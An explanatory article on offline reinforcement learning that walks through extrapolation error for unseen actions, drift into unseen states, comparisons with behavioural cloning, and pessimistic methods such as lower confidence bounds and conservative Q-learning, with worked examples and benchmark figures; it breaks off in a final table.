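# Pessimism and behaviour regularisation in offline reinforcement learning, and the case that unseen states matter more

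## Learning to act from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without any new trials during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. This trial and error is easy in a simulator but often unacceptable outside one. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as examples. In these settings, the patients, students or customers are part of the environment, accurate simulators of them are hard to build, and an untrained program's mistakes can harm them. But records of normal operation often exist already.

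Offline reinforcement learning has fallen short of expectations, and researchers disagree about why. For years, most thought the cause was errors in the estimated values of actions missing from the dataset, so they developed remedies that either lower doubtful estimates or keep the program close to the recorded behaviour. Since 2024, several studies have attributed more of the shortfall to other causes, particularly situations the program first encounters after training.

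### A robot in a maze

A robot moves through a maze of squares. Its *state* is the square it occupies, and its *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. It receives a *reward* of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. A *policy* assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. Following a policy from a starting square produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards.

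The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of moves before it and the *discount* γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the exit on its fifth move earns a return of about 0.66, and one that needs twenty moves earns about 0.14, so a higher return means a shorter route. A task's *horizon*, usually written H, is the number of steps over which it requires planning.

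In offline RL, the program learns from logs of earlier drives and never drives the robot itself. The logs are split into single steps (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the logs, which may be a person, a script, an earlier program or a mixture of these. The earlier drives need not have aimed at the exit. In the maze datasets from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a planner picked one random goal after another and a controller drove to each, but the test is to find the shortest path to one particular goal.

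### Copying and recombining

The simplest use of such logs is *behavioural cloning* (BC), a form of supervised learning in which a program learns to predict the logged action from the logged state. BC ignores rewards, so its quality depends on how good the logged drives are. Suppose nine drives start at square A, move to a junction B next to it and continue into a dead end. A tenth drive starts elsewhere, passes through B and reaches the exit two moves later. A program that clones these drives faithfully will turn the wrong way at B nine times in ten.

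Offline RL adds an estimate of consequences. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A common way to learn it is to go through the logged steps repeatedly and move each estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This target is used to estimate the values of the best possible policy. To evaluate some other policy, the program replaces the best action's value with an average over the actions that policy would choose. Either way, the target contains another estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*.

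In the maze, the last move before the exit ends up with a value of 1. The move from B towards the exit is then worth 0.9, and the move from A into B is worth 0.81, although no drive from A reached the exit. The last step, *policy extraction*, turns the Q-function into a policy. The maze robot has only four possible moves, so it can take the one with the highest value. A robot arm with continuous motions usually needs a second network for this, which can be trained in several ways.

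Fu and colleagues call this recombination *stitching*. For example, a program can combine logs of trips from A to B and from B to C into a route from A to C. Stitching is the main advantage that offline RL promises over cloning. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a cooking example. A robot that has cooked one soup with onion and meat and another with carrots and cucumber might learn to cook one with onions and carrots without any new practice.

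Stitching works because trajectories share states. Jiang and Xie contrast it with methods that judge a new policy by reweighting whole logged trajectories. Those methods need data on entire sequences of actions, and their error bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. Estimating values requires only that each state and action along the new route appear somewhere in the data.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

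To do better than the logs, a policy has to depart from them, and the departure can cause trouble at two separate moments.

During training, the update uses the largest Q-value at s′. The state s′ is in the logs because some drive reached it, but some of the actions the maximum is taken over may not be. If no drive ever turned north at B, the neural network that stores the Q-function can only extrapolate the value of turning north there from the data it was trained on. Turning north at B is an *unseen action*. The error in its value is called extrapolation error, and bootstrapping spreads it to other estimates.

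After training, the robot follows its new policy and may reach an *unseen state*, a square that no drive visited. Even if every value on the logged squares is correct, the robot can fail there because the policy has no data on what to do. In the toy maze, where moves are exact, a robot that starts on a familiar square and takes only logged actions will stay on logged squares. A physical robot can drift out of the data through a series of ordinary-looking actions, because its position varies continuously and its wheels slip. It may also begin a task from a position that no log contains.

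Levine and colleagues discussed both problems in 2020, introducing unseen states through behavioural cloning. Suppose a policy has learned from correct actions and errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the data. Drawing on a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, they showed that the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps is H²ε plus a constant. The bound grows with H² because a mistake at any of the H steps can take the policy to states unlike those in the data, where it may err at every remaining step. If the learner could gather states under its own policy and obtain the correct action for each, the bound would drop to Hε plus a constant. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1. Levine and colleagues called the example "somewhat orthogonal" to their subject, but also a warning about any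 policy trained from an offline dataset.

For offline RL itself, they ranked unseen actions as a worse problem than unseen states. A shift in states, they wrote, "has no effect on training", because the program evaluates its policy and Q-function only in logged states until deployment. Unseen actions, however, corrupt the training targets. Worse, a policy trained to maximise the Q-function will favour the actions that the Q-function overrates, and without new trials nothing corrects the error. They called this "one of the largest obstacles" to using Q-function methods offline.

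They also thought that holding the new policy close to the behaviour policy would help with both problems, because it keeps the policy away from unseen actions and limits how far the visited states can drift. They conceded that the guarantee on states is very loose, and that the restraint may considerably reduce performance where the behaviour policy is poor. Their list of open problems includes small departures at each step that add up to "severe *state* distribution shift at test time", and the possibility that excessive pessimism was already lowering benchmark scores. In this older account, they therefore considered unseen states but gave priority to unseen actions, because those spoil the learning itself.

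### The test suites

Much of the later evidence comes from four collections of simulated tasks. They differ mainly in *coverage* (how much of the relevant range of states and actions a dataset contains) and in how far the test departs from the training data.

- D4RL, the suite by Fu and colleagues, combines walking, maze, driving and manipulation tasks with logs from partly trained programs, scripted controllers and people.
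- ExORL, by Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, consists of logs from programs that explored without any reward, to which the researchers added task rewards afterwards; its coverage is broader than D4RL's.
- Procgen, by Cobbe and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, which measures how well a policy copes with levels it has not played.
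- OGBench, by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets for policies that must reach any goal on request, with tasks of up to about 3,000 steps against roughly 400 in D4RL's ant maze.

### The comparison with human demonstrations

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that offline RL often did much worse than cloning, although it had the same logs and the rewards as well. Their simulated robot arms had to lift a cube, drop a can into a bin, fit a square nut onto a rod or pass a hammer from one arm to another, with a reward only for completing the task. Some datasets held 200 demonstrations by one experienced person steering the arm remotely. Others came from an RL program at successive stages of training, and so mixed good attempts with bad ones.

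The study included two well-known offline RL algorithms. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that resemble those in the data, a form of *behaviour regularisation*. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the data do not support, which is *pessimism*. Both therefore already addressed the problem of unseen actions. The table gives the best success rate from each training run, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

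| Task and source of data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, RL program | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, RL program | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, skilled person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square nut, skilled person | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Hammer, skilled person | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Can, paired success and failure | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

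BCQ beat cloning on the machine-generated logs but lost to it on all the human logs shown here. The bottom row is the most awkward result for offline RL. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a failure in which the can landed outside the bin. Cloning ignores the rewards that distinguish the two, so algorithms that use rewards should have won easily.

To explain the results on human data, Mandlekar and colleagues noted that people do not act only on what is in front of them at each instant, and that they differ in skill and strategy. This fits the strong results of cloning with memory, which takes recent history into account. It does not explain why plain cloning beat BCQ, since plain cloning has no memory either. Value estimates could still help on human data. IRIS, which combines them with memory, had the best score on the paired test, 75.3%.

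Poor tuning was another possible reason for CQL's weak results. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) confirmed that CQL used naively on expert data often does no better than cloning. When they tuned it without any new trials, it usually did better. On one scripted grasping task, tuning raised its success rate from 20.0% to 49.7%, compared with 17.4% for cloning. On human demonstrations, tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering a nail (78.1% to 71.0%) but worse at opening a door (79.1% to 86.3%).

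Changing the data made a bigger difference than tuning. On three manipulation tasks, CQL trained on deliberately imperfect demonstrations succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, while cloning the same amount of expert data succeeded 15% to 33% of the time. Imperfect demonstrations deviate from the ideal path, so they contain states that an expert never visits.

The theory in the same paper supports this. If the logs come from a flawless expert and test conditions match, cloning falls short only because of states missing from the dataset. In the worst case, the shortfall is proportional to |S|H/N, where |S| is the number of states, H the horizon and N the number of logged steps. Rewards help little because every logged action is already right, and no offline method can improve on that rate without some assumption about how to generalise to unseen states.

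Recent results fit this division. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compares cloning with implicit Q-learning, an offline RL algorithm that avoids evaluating unseen actions, on data from many kinds of robot. Cloning scored 63.31 and implicit Q-learning 63.39 on one expert dataset, and they scored 49.71 and 54.61 respectively on one of mostly suboptimal trajectories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes cloning the first baseline for any offline RL study.

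Large-scale robot control still relies mainly on behavioural cloning, according to Park and Levine (2026) in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They also reproduce an odd result that practitioners had reported: cloned policies often keep improving while they overfit their data. One explanation they consider, with only indirect evidence so far, is that an overfitted policy follows the nearest recorded motion closely and so avoids drifting into unseen states.

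In 2021, however, few researchers looked to unseen states to explain why a method that ignores rewards had beaten offline RL. According to *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), the conventional view was that the value function was at fault.

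## The older diagnosis: wrong values for actions never tried

Researchers who blamed the value function pointed to a specific mechanism, which they could write down in a few lines and observe in simulated robots.

The problem starts with the update target, which uses the maximum value over the actions available in the next state. Suppose a logged step ends in a state where the robot could take ten actions, but the logs contain only one of them. The values of the other nine are extrapolations, some too high and some too low. Taking the maximum favours the ones that are too high, so the target tends to be too high even if the extrapolations are right on average.

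Bootstrapping then copies the error into the value of the logged action that led to this state, and on later passes into the values of earlier steps. The network also uses the same weights to compute all its values, so raising the values of logged actions usually raises those of unseen actions too. The next maximum is then taken over higher values.

### A state that loops to itself

Take a single state in which every action earns a reward of 0 and leads back to the same state. The true value of every action is 0. The logs contain action a but never action b, and the network always rates b 0.1 above a. With a discount of 0.99, the update for a is:

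Q(a) ← 0 + 0.99 × (Q(a) + 0.1)

If the value starts at 0, it is 0.099 after the first update, about 0.197 after the second and about 6.3 after the hundredth. It levels off at 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9.9. An error of 0.1 in the value of an action nobody took has therefore become an error of 9.9 in the value of an action in the logs. The multiplier is γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 here and 9 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the problem is worse for programs that look further ahead.

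The training error does not reveal the problem, because at the end the prediction for the logged step and its target are both 9.9, which looks like a perfect fit.

The outcome depends on how the network generalises. In a lookup table, Q(b) would stay at 0.1 and Q(a) would settle at 0.099, because changing one entry leaves the other alone. More generally, suppose Q(b) rises by k whenever Q(a) rises by 1. Q(a) then settles at 0.099/(1 − 0.99k), which is about 0.2 for k = 0.5 and 9.9 for k = 1. If k is above about 1.01, the estimates grow without limit.

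Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found this runaway case in real networks and called it self-excitation. In a plain two-layer network, a small change in the value at one point changed the value at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. On D4RL tasks, the highest-rated actions moved to the edge of the permitted range as the values diverged. From measurements at steps 450 to 500 of one run, they predicted that training would collapse at step 605, and it did. They left out the slowly updated copy of the Q-network that practical algorithms use for their targets, which is one of the usual restraints on this divergence.

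### How trying the action corrects the error

An online program that rates b highest will take b. It receives a reward of 0, returns to the same state and adds this step to its data. Q(b) now has a target, as Q(a) does, and both targets are 0.99 times the highest current value. If the network fits both, each round of updates lowers the highest value by 1%. It falls from 10 to about 3.7 after a hundred rounds and continues towards 0.

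An online program therefore corrects an overestimate by taking the action and seeing the result. It avoids actions that it rates too low, so it needs some deliberate exploration to correct those estimates. An overestimate can even be useful online, since it draws the program towards parts of the environment where it has little data. Offline, the program never takes b during training, so it may keep rating it at 10 throughout.

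### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They defined it as the error in value learning that arises when the states and actions in the dataset differ from those the current policy would visit, and they traced it to three related sources.

- **Absent data.** The dataset has no example of a state and action, or of anything similar, so the estimate may be arbitrarily bad. The looping state is a case of this.
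- **Model bias.** Where outcomes vary by chance, a finite dataset gives the wrong frequencies. If a robot's wheels slip on one move in ten and the only logged move north from a square happened to slip, the Q-function will treat slipping as certain.
- **Training mismatch.** Training weights each step by how often it occurs in the dataset. A network may therefore fit common actions well and fit badly the rare ones that the new policy prefers, even if the dataset contains enough examples of them.

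Reweighting the training steps to match the new policy can help with the mismatch, but not if the actions the policy prefers are missing from the data.

For problems small enough to store in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues also derived how the error builds up. The error at a state and action is the error from wrong next-state frequencies in the dataset plus γ times the average error at the next state and action under the policy. A policy can be evaluated without error for any rewards only if the dataset has the right next-state frequencies everywhere the policy goes. One example of each step is enough in a deterministic environment, but a random one may require infinitely many.

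One of their examples shows that the error can make a policy choose badly even when it never enters the targets. There are two states and two actions. The only reward is 1, for taking action 1 in the first state, which leads to the second. The best policy then takes action 0 to return to the first state and repeats the cycle. The dataset contains only these two optimal steps. An older method, which estimates values by averaging over similar logged states, learns both logged values correctly. With a discount of 0.99, they are about 50.3 for action 1 and 49.7 for action 0. But the method has only one example of each action, so it applies that example's value in both states. Action 1 therefore looks better in both, and the policy keeps choosing it in the second state, where it earns nothing.

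### Same data, different results

Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main experiments on simulated robots that must learn to move forward. Most used the one-legged Hopper, with further tests on the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The learning algorithm was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard choice for continuous actions. DDPG trains a Q-network and a second network that outputs the action with the highest Q-value. It is *off-policy*, so in principle it can learn from data from any policy. The researchers tested this by training a new DDPG agent only on data from another DDPG agent, in three settings.

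In the *final buffer* setting, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data varied. The new agent then learned from all million steps. In the *concurrent* setting, both agents trained at the same time for a million steps from the same growing store of data, but only the first agent acted, with less noise than in the final buffer setting. In the *imitation* setting, a fully trained expert agent recorded a million steps. The experts came from the best five of fifteen training runs.

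In all three settings, the new agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. On the varied data of the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable. On the expert data, it soon began to choose actions that the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn, although plain behaviour cloning did well on the same data.

The concurrent result is the most informative. The two agents had the same algorithm, network design and data, and differed only in their random starting weights and in which one acted. Yet the passive agent fell far behind in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the active agent stayed stable. The data held enough information for DDPG to learn the task, because the active agent had learned it, but the passive agent had no chance to test its own mistakes.

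DDPG did learn successfully in two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the tasks' small range of states and actions, which random behaviour could cover.

### Why more data did not help

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, described how the errors accumulate over successive rounds of training. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the gap between the Q-value after round k and the true optimal value. Let δₖ(s, a) be the new error made in round k, the gap between the Q-value and the target it should have matched. Then:

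ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states. Each round can pass back the worst error at the next state, multiplied by the discount γ, and add a new error. If the new errors never exceed δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99. In the looping state, the new error at the unseen action is 0.1 in every round, and the action's value ends at 10, exactly this limit. Training directly reduces δ only at logged states and actions, so Kumar and colleagues expected it to stay large elsewhere.

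They then tested whether a larger dataset would solve the problem by training soft actor-critic, another standard off-policy algorithm, on expert data for HalfCheetah and varying the number of logged steps. The policy's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were hugely positive, and extra data did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues later described the learning curves as "unlearning", because the return first improves, then falls sharply as training continues. The pattern resembles overfitting, except that overfitting should ease as the dataset grows and the unlearning did not.

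In the looping state, a million more copies of the logged step would leave the final value at 9.9, because none of them contains action b. More data from the same expert mostly adds examples of the actions the expert already favours. It improves the estimates for those actions but does little for the others, and the maximum will select one of the others.

If this account is right, the kind of data should matter more than the amount, and poor data may be better than expert data. Kumar and colleagues found signs of this when they trained an ordinary off-policy algorithm on a million steps from a random, half-trained or near-optimal policy. The algorithm often did well on the random data, where every action was equally likely and so none was unseen, but it failed on the near-optimal data, which contained no mistakes to learn from.

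Results on Atari video games support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained several algorithms on 10 million steps from a single half-trained policy in each of nine games. Even the best of the three standard off-policy algorithms generally scored below the noisy policy that had produced the data. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier obtained good results from the same kinds of algorithm, using 50 million steps logged over an agent's whole training. Their data were more varied because they came from many successive policies, but there were also five times as many steps, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to variety.

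### Failure without bootstrapping

The concurrent experiment left the cause of the passive agent's failure unclear. The agent had wrong values for unseen actions, and bootstrapping spread the errors, but either problem alone might have been enough to ruin the policy. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on 57 Atari games and then examined these possible causes separately.

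The passive agent again generally learned poorly from data that were sufficient for its active twin. In about 12 of the 57 games, it strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. The researchers then gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so that both networks were trained to predict the same values. This eliminated the overestimation, but the performance gap shrank only a little, except in the easiest games.

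They also tested agents that started out competent. They froze a trained agent, let it generate data and continued to train an exact copy of it on those data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed just as badly when the copy learned without bootstrapping, by predicting the returns that the frozen agent obtained. Those predictions were accurate for the actions that the frozen agent usually took but badly wrong for the actions it rarely took. Some were too high, which is enough to mislead a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted value.

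Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. The older diagnosis is still right that wrong values for rarely tried actions are the problem, but these values can spoil a policy directly, as in the two-state example, without first spreading through the targets. Other results supported the focus on actions. The passive agent did better when the active agent acted more randomly and so tried more alternatives. It also did much better when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and when half did, the gap between the two agents vanished.

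### What the experiments left open

All the failures described so far involve algorithms designed for online learning, with no protection against unseen actions. There is strong evidence that when these algorithms couldn't act in the environment, wrong values for unseen actions could ruin a policy, even if the dataset was large, came from an expert or had been sufficient for another agent.

The methods that followed were built to prevent this failure, so the same evidence does much less to explain why they fall short. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed alongside their experiments, kept its value estimates stable. In the Atari benchmark, a version of it beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched a noise-free version of the policy that collected the data. Fujimoto and colleagues called this closer to "robust imitation"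 than to true offline learning when the data contain little exploration. The remaining shortfall could come from a constraint that is too tight, from data with nothing better to offer or from value estimates that are stable but still wrong. BEAR, a method from Kumar and colleagues, also restricts the policy to actions that the data support, yet its performance sometimes still declined in long training runs. Kumar and colleagues left constraining the states a policy visits, as well as its actions, to future work.

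The experiments could not separate the effects of unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states either. Every score came from running the policy in the environment, where one bad action in a familiar state can lead to an unfamiliar state, so a low score could be due to either. Fujimoto and colleagues themselves explained the concurrent result partly by differences in the states that the two agents' initial policies would visit. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the central role to a drift in states at test time, set off by small errors in behaviour. But they also found that the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, so much of the disagreement was already present in familiar states.

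One of their side experiments comes closest to separating the effect of unseen actions from that of unseen states. They trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action in each logged state, including actions the active agent never took. This removes most of the problem of unseen actions in familiar states. The performance gap shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games, which is good evidence for the older diagnosis. In other games part of the gap remained, which must come either from imperfect copying or from states outside the data.

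## The case for pessimistic value estimates

Pessimism lowers doubtful value estimates before they can influence the policy. The simplest example is a *bandit*, a task with a single state in which the program picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward.

Suppose the logs contain 400 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.6, and 4 pulls of arm B, with an average of 0.9. A greedy rule takes B because its average is higher. A pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each average, and the penalty is larger for arms with less data. If the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of pulls, it is 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. The adjusted values are 0.55 and 0.40, so the pessimistic rule takes A. Each adjusted value is a *lower confidence bound* (LCB), which the true average probably exceeds.

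The pessimistic choice is right if B's four pulls were lucky and its true average is below 0.6. If B's true average really is 0.9, the choice loses an average of 0.3 in reward on every future pull, and a program that never tries B again will not collect the data needed to correct the mistake. If there are only two arms, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the logs are the only information about the arms, the probability that B is better is about 88%.

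Pessimism becomes more attractive as the number of poorly sampled arms grows. Suppose there are twenty arms like B, each with 4 pulls and a true average of 0.5. Each has about a one-in-three chance of averaging more than 0.6 in the logs. At least one almost certainly will, so the greedy rule will choose one of them instead of A. The pessimistic rule would choose one only if it averaged more than 1.05, and the chance that any of the twenty does so is about 24%. A larger penalty would lower that chance. Most offline RL problems are closer to the twenty-arm case. A robot with continuous motions, for example, has infinitely many possible actions, and the logs contain few of them.

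### Why covering one good policy is enough

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the rule from bandits to tasks with many steps. Their *pessimistic value iteration* starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. Estimate the value of each action from the logged rewards and the values already computed for the next step.
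2. Subtract a penalty at least as large as the likely error in that estimate.
3. Raise any negative result to 0, and cap the rest at the most reward that the remaining steps could give.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and pass its value back to the step before.

In a task small enough to store in a table, the penalty can depend on counts, as in the bandit. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to H/√n, where H is the horizon and n is how many times the logs contain that action in that state at that step. An action with no data gets the same penalty as an action with one example.

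Pessimism's benefit is easiest to see in a bandit, where the pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each arm's estimated value and chooses the arm with the highest result. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Each result is then a lower bound on that arm's true value, and the best arm's lower bound is at most twice its penalty below its true value. The chosen arm's lower bound is at least as high, so the rule loses at most twice the best arm's penalty, however poor the data on the other arms. The greedy rule, which chooses the arm with the highest estimate, can lose as much as the error on the best arm plus the error on the arm it chose, and the logs may barely cover the chosen arm.

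Jin and colleagues proved the same result for tasks with many steps. If the penalties are large enough, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Penalties elsewhere do not enter the bound. In a maze, the logs must therefore cover one good route to the exit but can contain almost no data on the dead ends. Earlier theory usually required data on everything that any policy might do, because an overestimate anywhere could lead a greedy policy to choose a bad action. Pessimism removes the overestimates, and an underestimate does harm only if it makes the policy reject the good route.

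Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measured this kind of coverage with a number, C*. The best policy would visit each state-action pair at most C* times as often as the pair occurs in the data. C* equals 1 if the data come from the best policy. In the bandit with 404 pulls, it is 1.01 if A is the best arm and 101 if B is. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected loss of the LCB rule is at most √(C*/N), where N is the number of pulls. This bound is 0.05 if A is best and 0.5 if B is best, the same as the two penalties.

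The greedy rule can fail even when C* is close to 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that for any dataset size of at least 500 pulls, there is a bandit where the logging policy pulls the best arm at least 91% of the time, yet the greedy rule loses almost 0.3 on average.

Their results also connect pessimism to cloning. In a task with several states but only one decision, the LCB rule's loss is at most about √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, where S is the number of states. With expert data, C* is 1, so the first term vanishes and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the same rate as cloning. With mixed data, the first term dominates and the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. The LCB rule achieves the best possible rate in both cases, and the user doesn't need to know which kind of data they have. In longer tasks, the proof doesn't establish that the rate is the best possible when the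 data are close to expert quality.

The LCB rule is not always optimal, even in the simplest case, a bandit with one state. If the best arm accounts for more than half of the pulls, a program can copy the most common choice, and its expected loss falls exponentially with the number of pulls, N. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the LCB penalty can achieve this rate and also do well when the best arm accounts for a minority of the pulls.

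These guarantees have two limits that matter for the dispute over unseen states. First, the penalty must exceed the error everywhere, which is easy to ensure with a table of counts but hard with a neural network. Second, the data must cover the states along the best route as well as the actions. If that route crosses a square that no drive visited, the bound allows a large loss, and pessimism does not supply the missing information.

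### Optimistic rules in the worst case

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) questioned whether theory favours pessimism. They studied bandit rules that add α/√n to each arm's average reward, where n is the number of times that arm was pulled, and then choose the arm with the highest result. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive α makes it optimistic. They proved that all these rules are *minimax optimal* within a wide range of α, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss when the number of pulls of each arm is fixed.

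In the example of arms A and B, four pulls leave B's true average very uncertain. A pessimistic rule does badly if B is better than it looks, and an optimistic rule does badly if B is worse. These losses can be about equally large because both depend on how uncertain B's average is.

Comparing the rules on individual problems, instead of by their worst case, does not show which is better either. Xiao and colleagues proved that if a rule does as well as possible on one problem, there is another problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than some other rule's. For instance, an optimistic rule does better than a pessimistic one when the logs contain thousands of pulls of the bad arms and hardly any of the good ones. The optimistic rule then has enough data to rule out the bad arms, while the pessimistic rule picks the best of them.

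But such cases may be rare. Suppose the logs cover m randomly chosen arms out of k well. Optimism has the better guarantee only if those are exactly the m worst arms. With five well-covered arms out of ten, this happens in only one of 252 possible selections. In simulations with two arms, pessimism and optimism each did best on half the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule was the best of the three quickly approached 100%.

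Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that does favour pessimism. They divided a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value from the same data. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of a logarithm of the dataset's size. For the greedy and optimistic rules, it can grow without such a limit. A rule can do well on this criterion despite missing a good arm that the data barely cover, but not if it misses one that they cover well.

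The objection is therefore compatible with the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who compared rules only on problems where the data cover the best arm to a given degree. This restriction excludes most cases where optimism does better. Together, the results support pessimism when the logs are likely to contain good behaviour, as records of normal operation often do, but support it much less when the best actions are probably ones nobody has tried.

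### How conservative Q-learning lowers values

A program that stores its values in a neural network cannot simply count how often each state and action occurs, because it may never see exactly the same state twice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the training objective instead. At the logged states, it minimises:

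α × (average Q under μ − average Q under β) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

Here β is the behaviour policy, μ is a set of action probabilities that the algorithm chooses, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The first term lowers the values of actions likely under μ and raises the values of actions common in the data. The last term is ordinary Q-learning.

In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the result for each action:

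Q = target − α(μ/β − 1)

In a state with two actions, the logs might contain the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, while μ gives each a probability of 50%. With α = 1, the first action's value changes by −(0.5/0.9 − 1), or about +0.44, and the second's by −(0.5/0.1 − 1), or −4. CQL has therefore raised the value of the common action above its target. But the average change under μ is 0.5 × 0.44 − 0.5 × 4, or about −1.78. This average can never be positive, because it equals −α times the sum of (μ − β)²/β over the actions. Under the behaviour policy, the average change is 0.

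The main theorem has the same form. If μ is the policy under evaluation and α is large enough to outweigh errors from limited data, the policy's estimated value in each logged state is at most its true value. The bound holds for the average over the policy's actions, so the estimated value of a particular action may still be too high. The deductions also accumulate through bootstrapping. If the policy meets the same two-action mismatch at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total deduction approaches 1.78/0.01, or 178.

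Kumar and colleagues considered a stricter version that leaves out the term raising the values of logged actions. In the example, it lowers the two values by about 0.56 and 5, so both end up too low. They preferred the looser version because only the policy's overall value needs to be protected from overestimation, and unnecessary underestimation can keep the policy from choosing good actions.

The proof assumes that every action has some data in every logged state, so it applies to rare actions more than to actions that nobody took. If an action has β = 0, the formula divides by zero, and in a table the action's estimated value would fall without limit. A network's generalisation usually prevents this, but then the simple calculation no longer describes what happens.

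Another weakness is that μ/β compares proportions and ignores the amount of data. With α fixed, the second action's value falls by 4 whether the logs contain ten visits to the state or ten million, whereas the bandit penalty would shrink towards zero as visits accumulated. The theory allows a smaller α when there are more data, but the user or a tuning procedure has to find it.

In practice, CQL chooses μ to favour the actions that the network currently rates highest, while keeping the probabilities spread out. The penalty then becomes:

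log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions

The first part of the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum action value. For two actions with values 5 and 3, it is about 5.13. If the logs contain only the action worth 3, the penalty is 5.13 − 3 = 2.13, and most of the downward pressure falls on the unseen action's value. If they contain only the action worth 5, the penalty is 0.13. Kumar and colleagues needed about 20 extra lines of code to add this penalty to standard algorithms.

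"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests CQL's lower bound on three Hopper datasets by comparing estimated values with the returns that the policies actually earned. CQL underestimated the returns by about 43, 11 and 7, and a stricter version underestimated them by about 151, 23 and 157. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 ordinary Q-networks still overestimated the returns by between about 2,500 and 885,000.

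The table compares CQL's original D4RL scores with those of cloning and the best of three earlier methods that keep the policy close to the data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Task and data | Cloning | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in medium maze, fixed start and goal pairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
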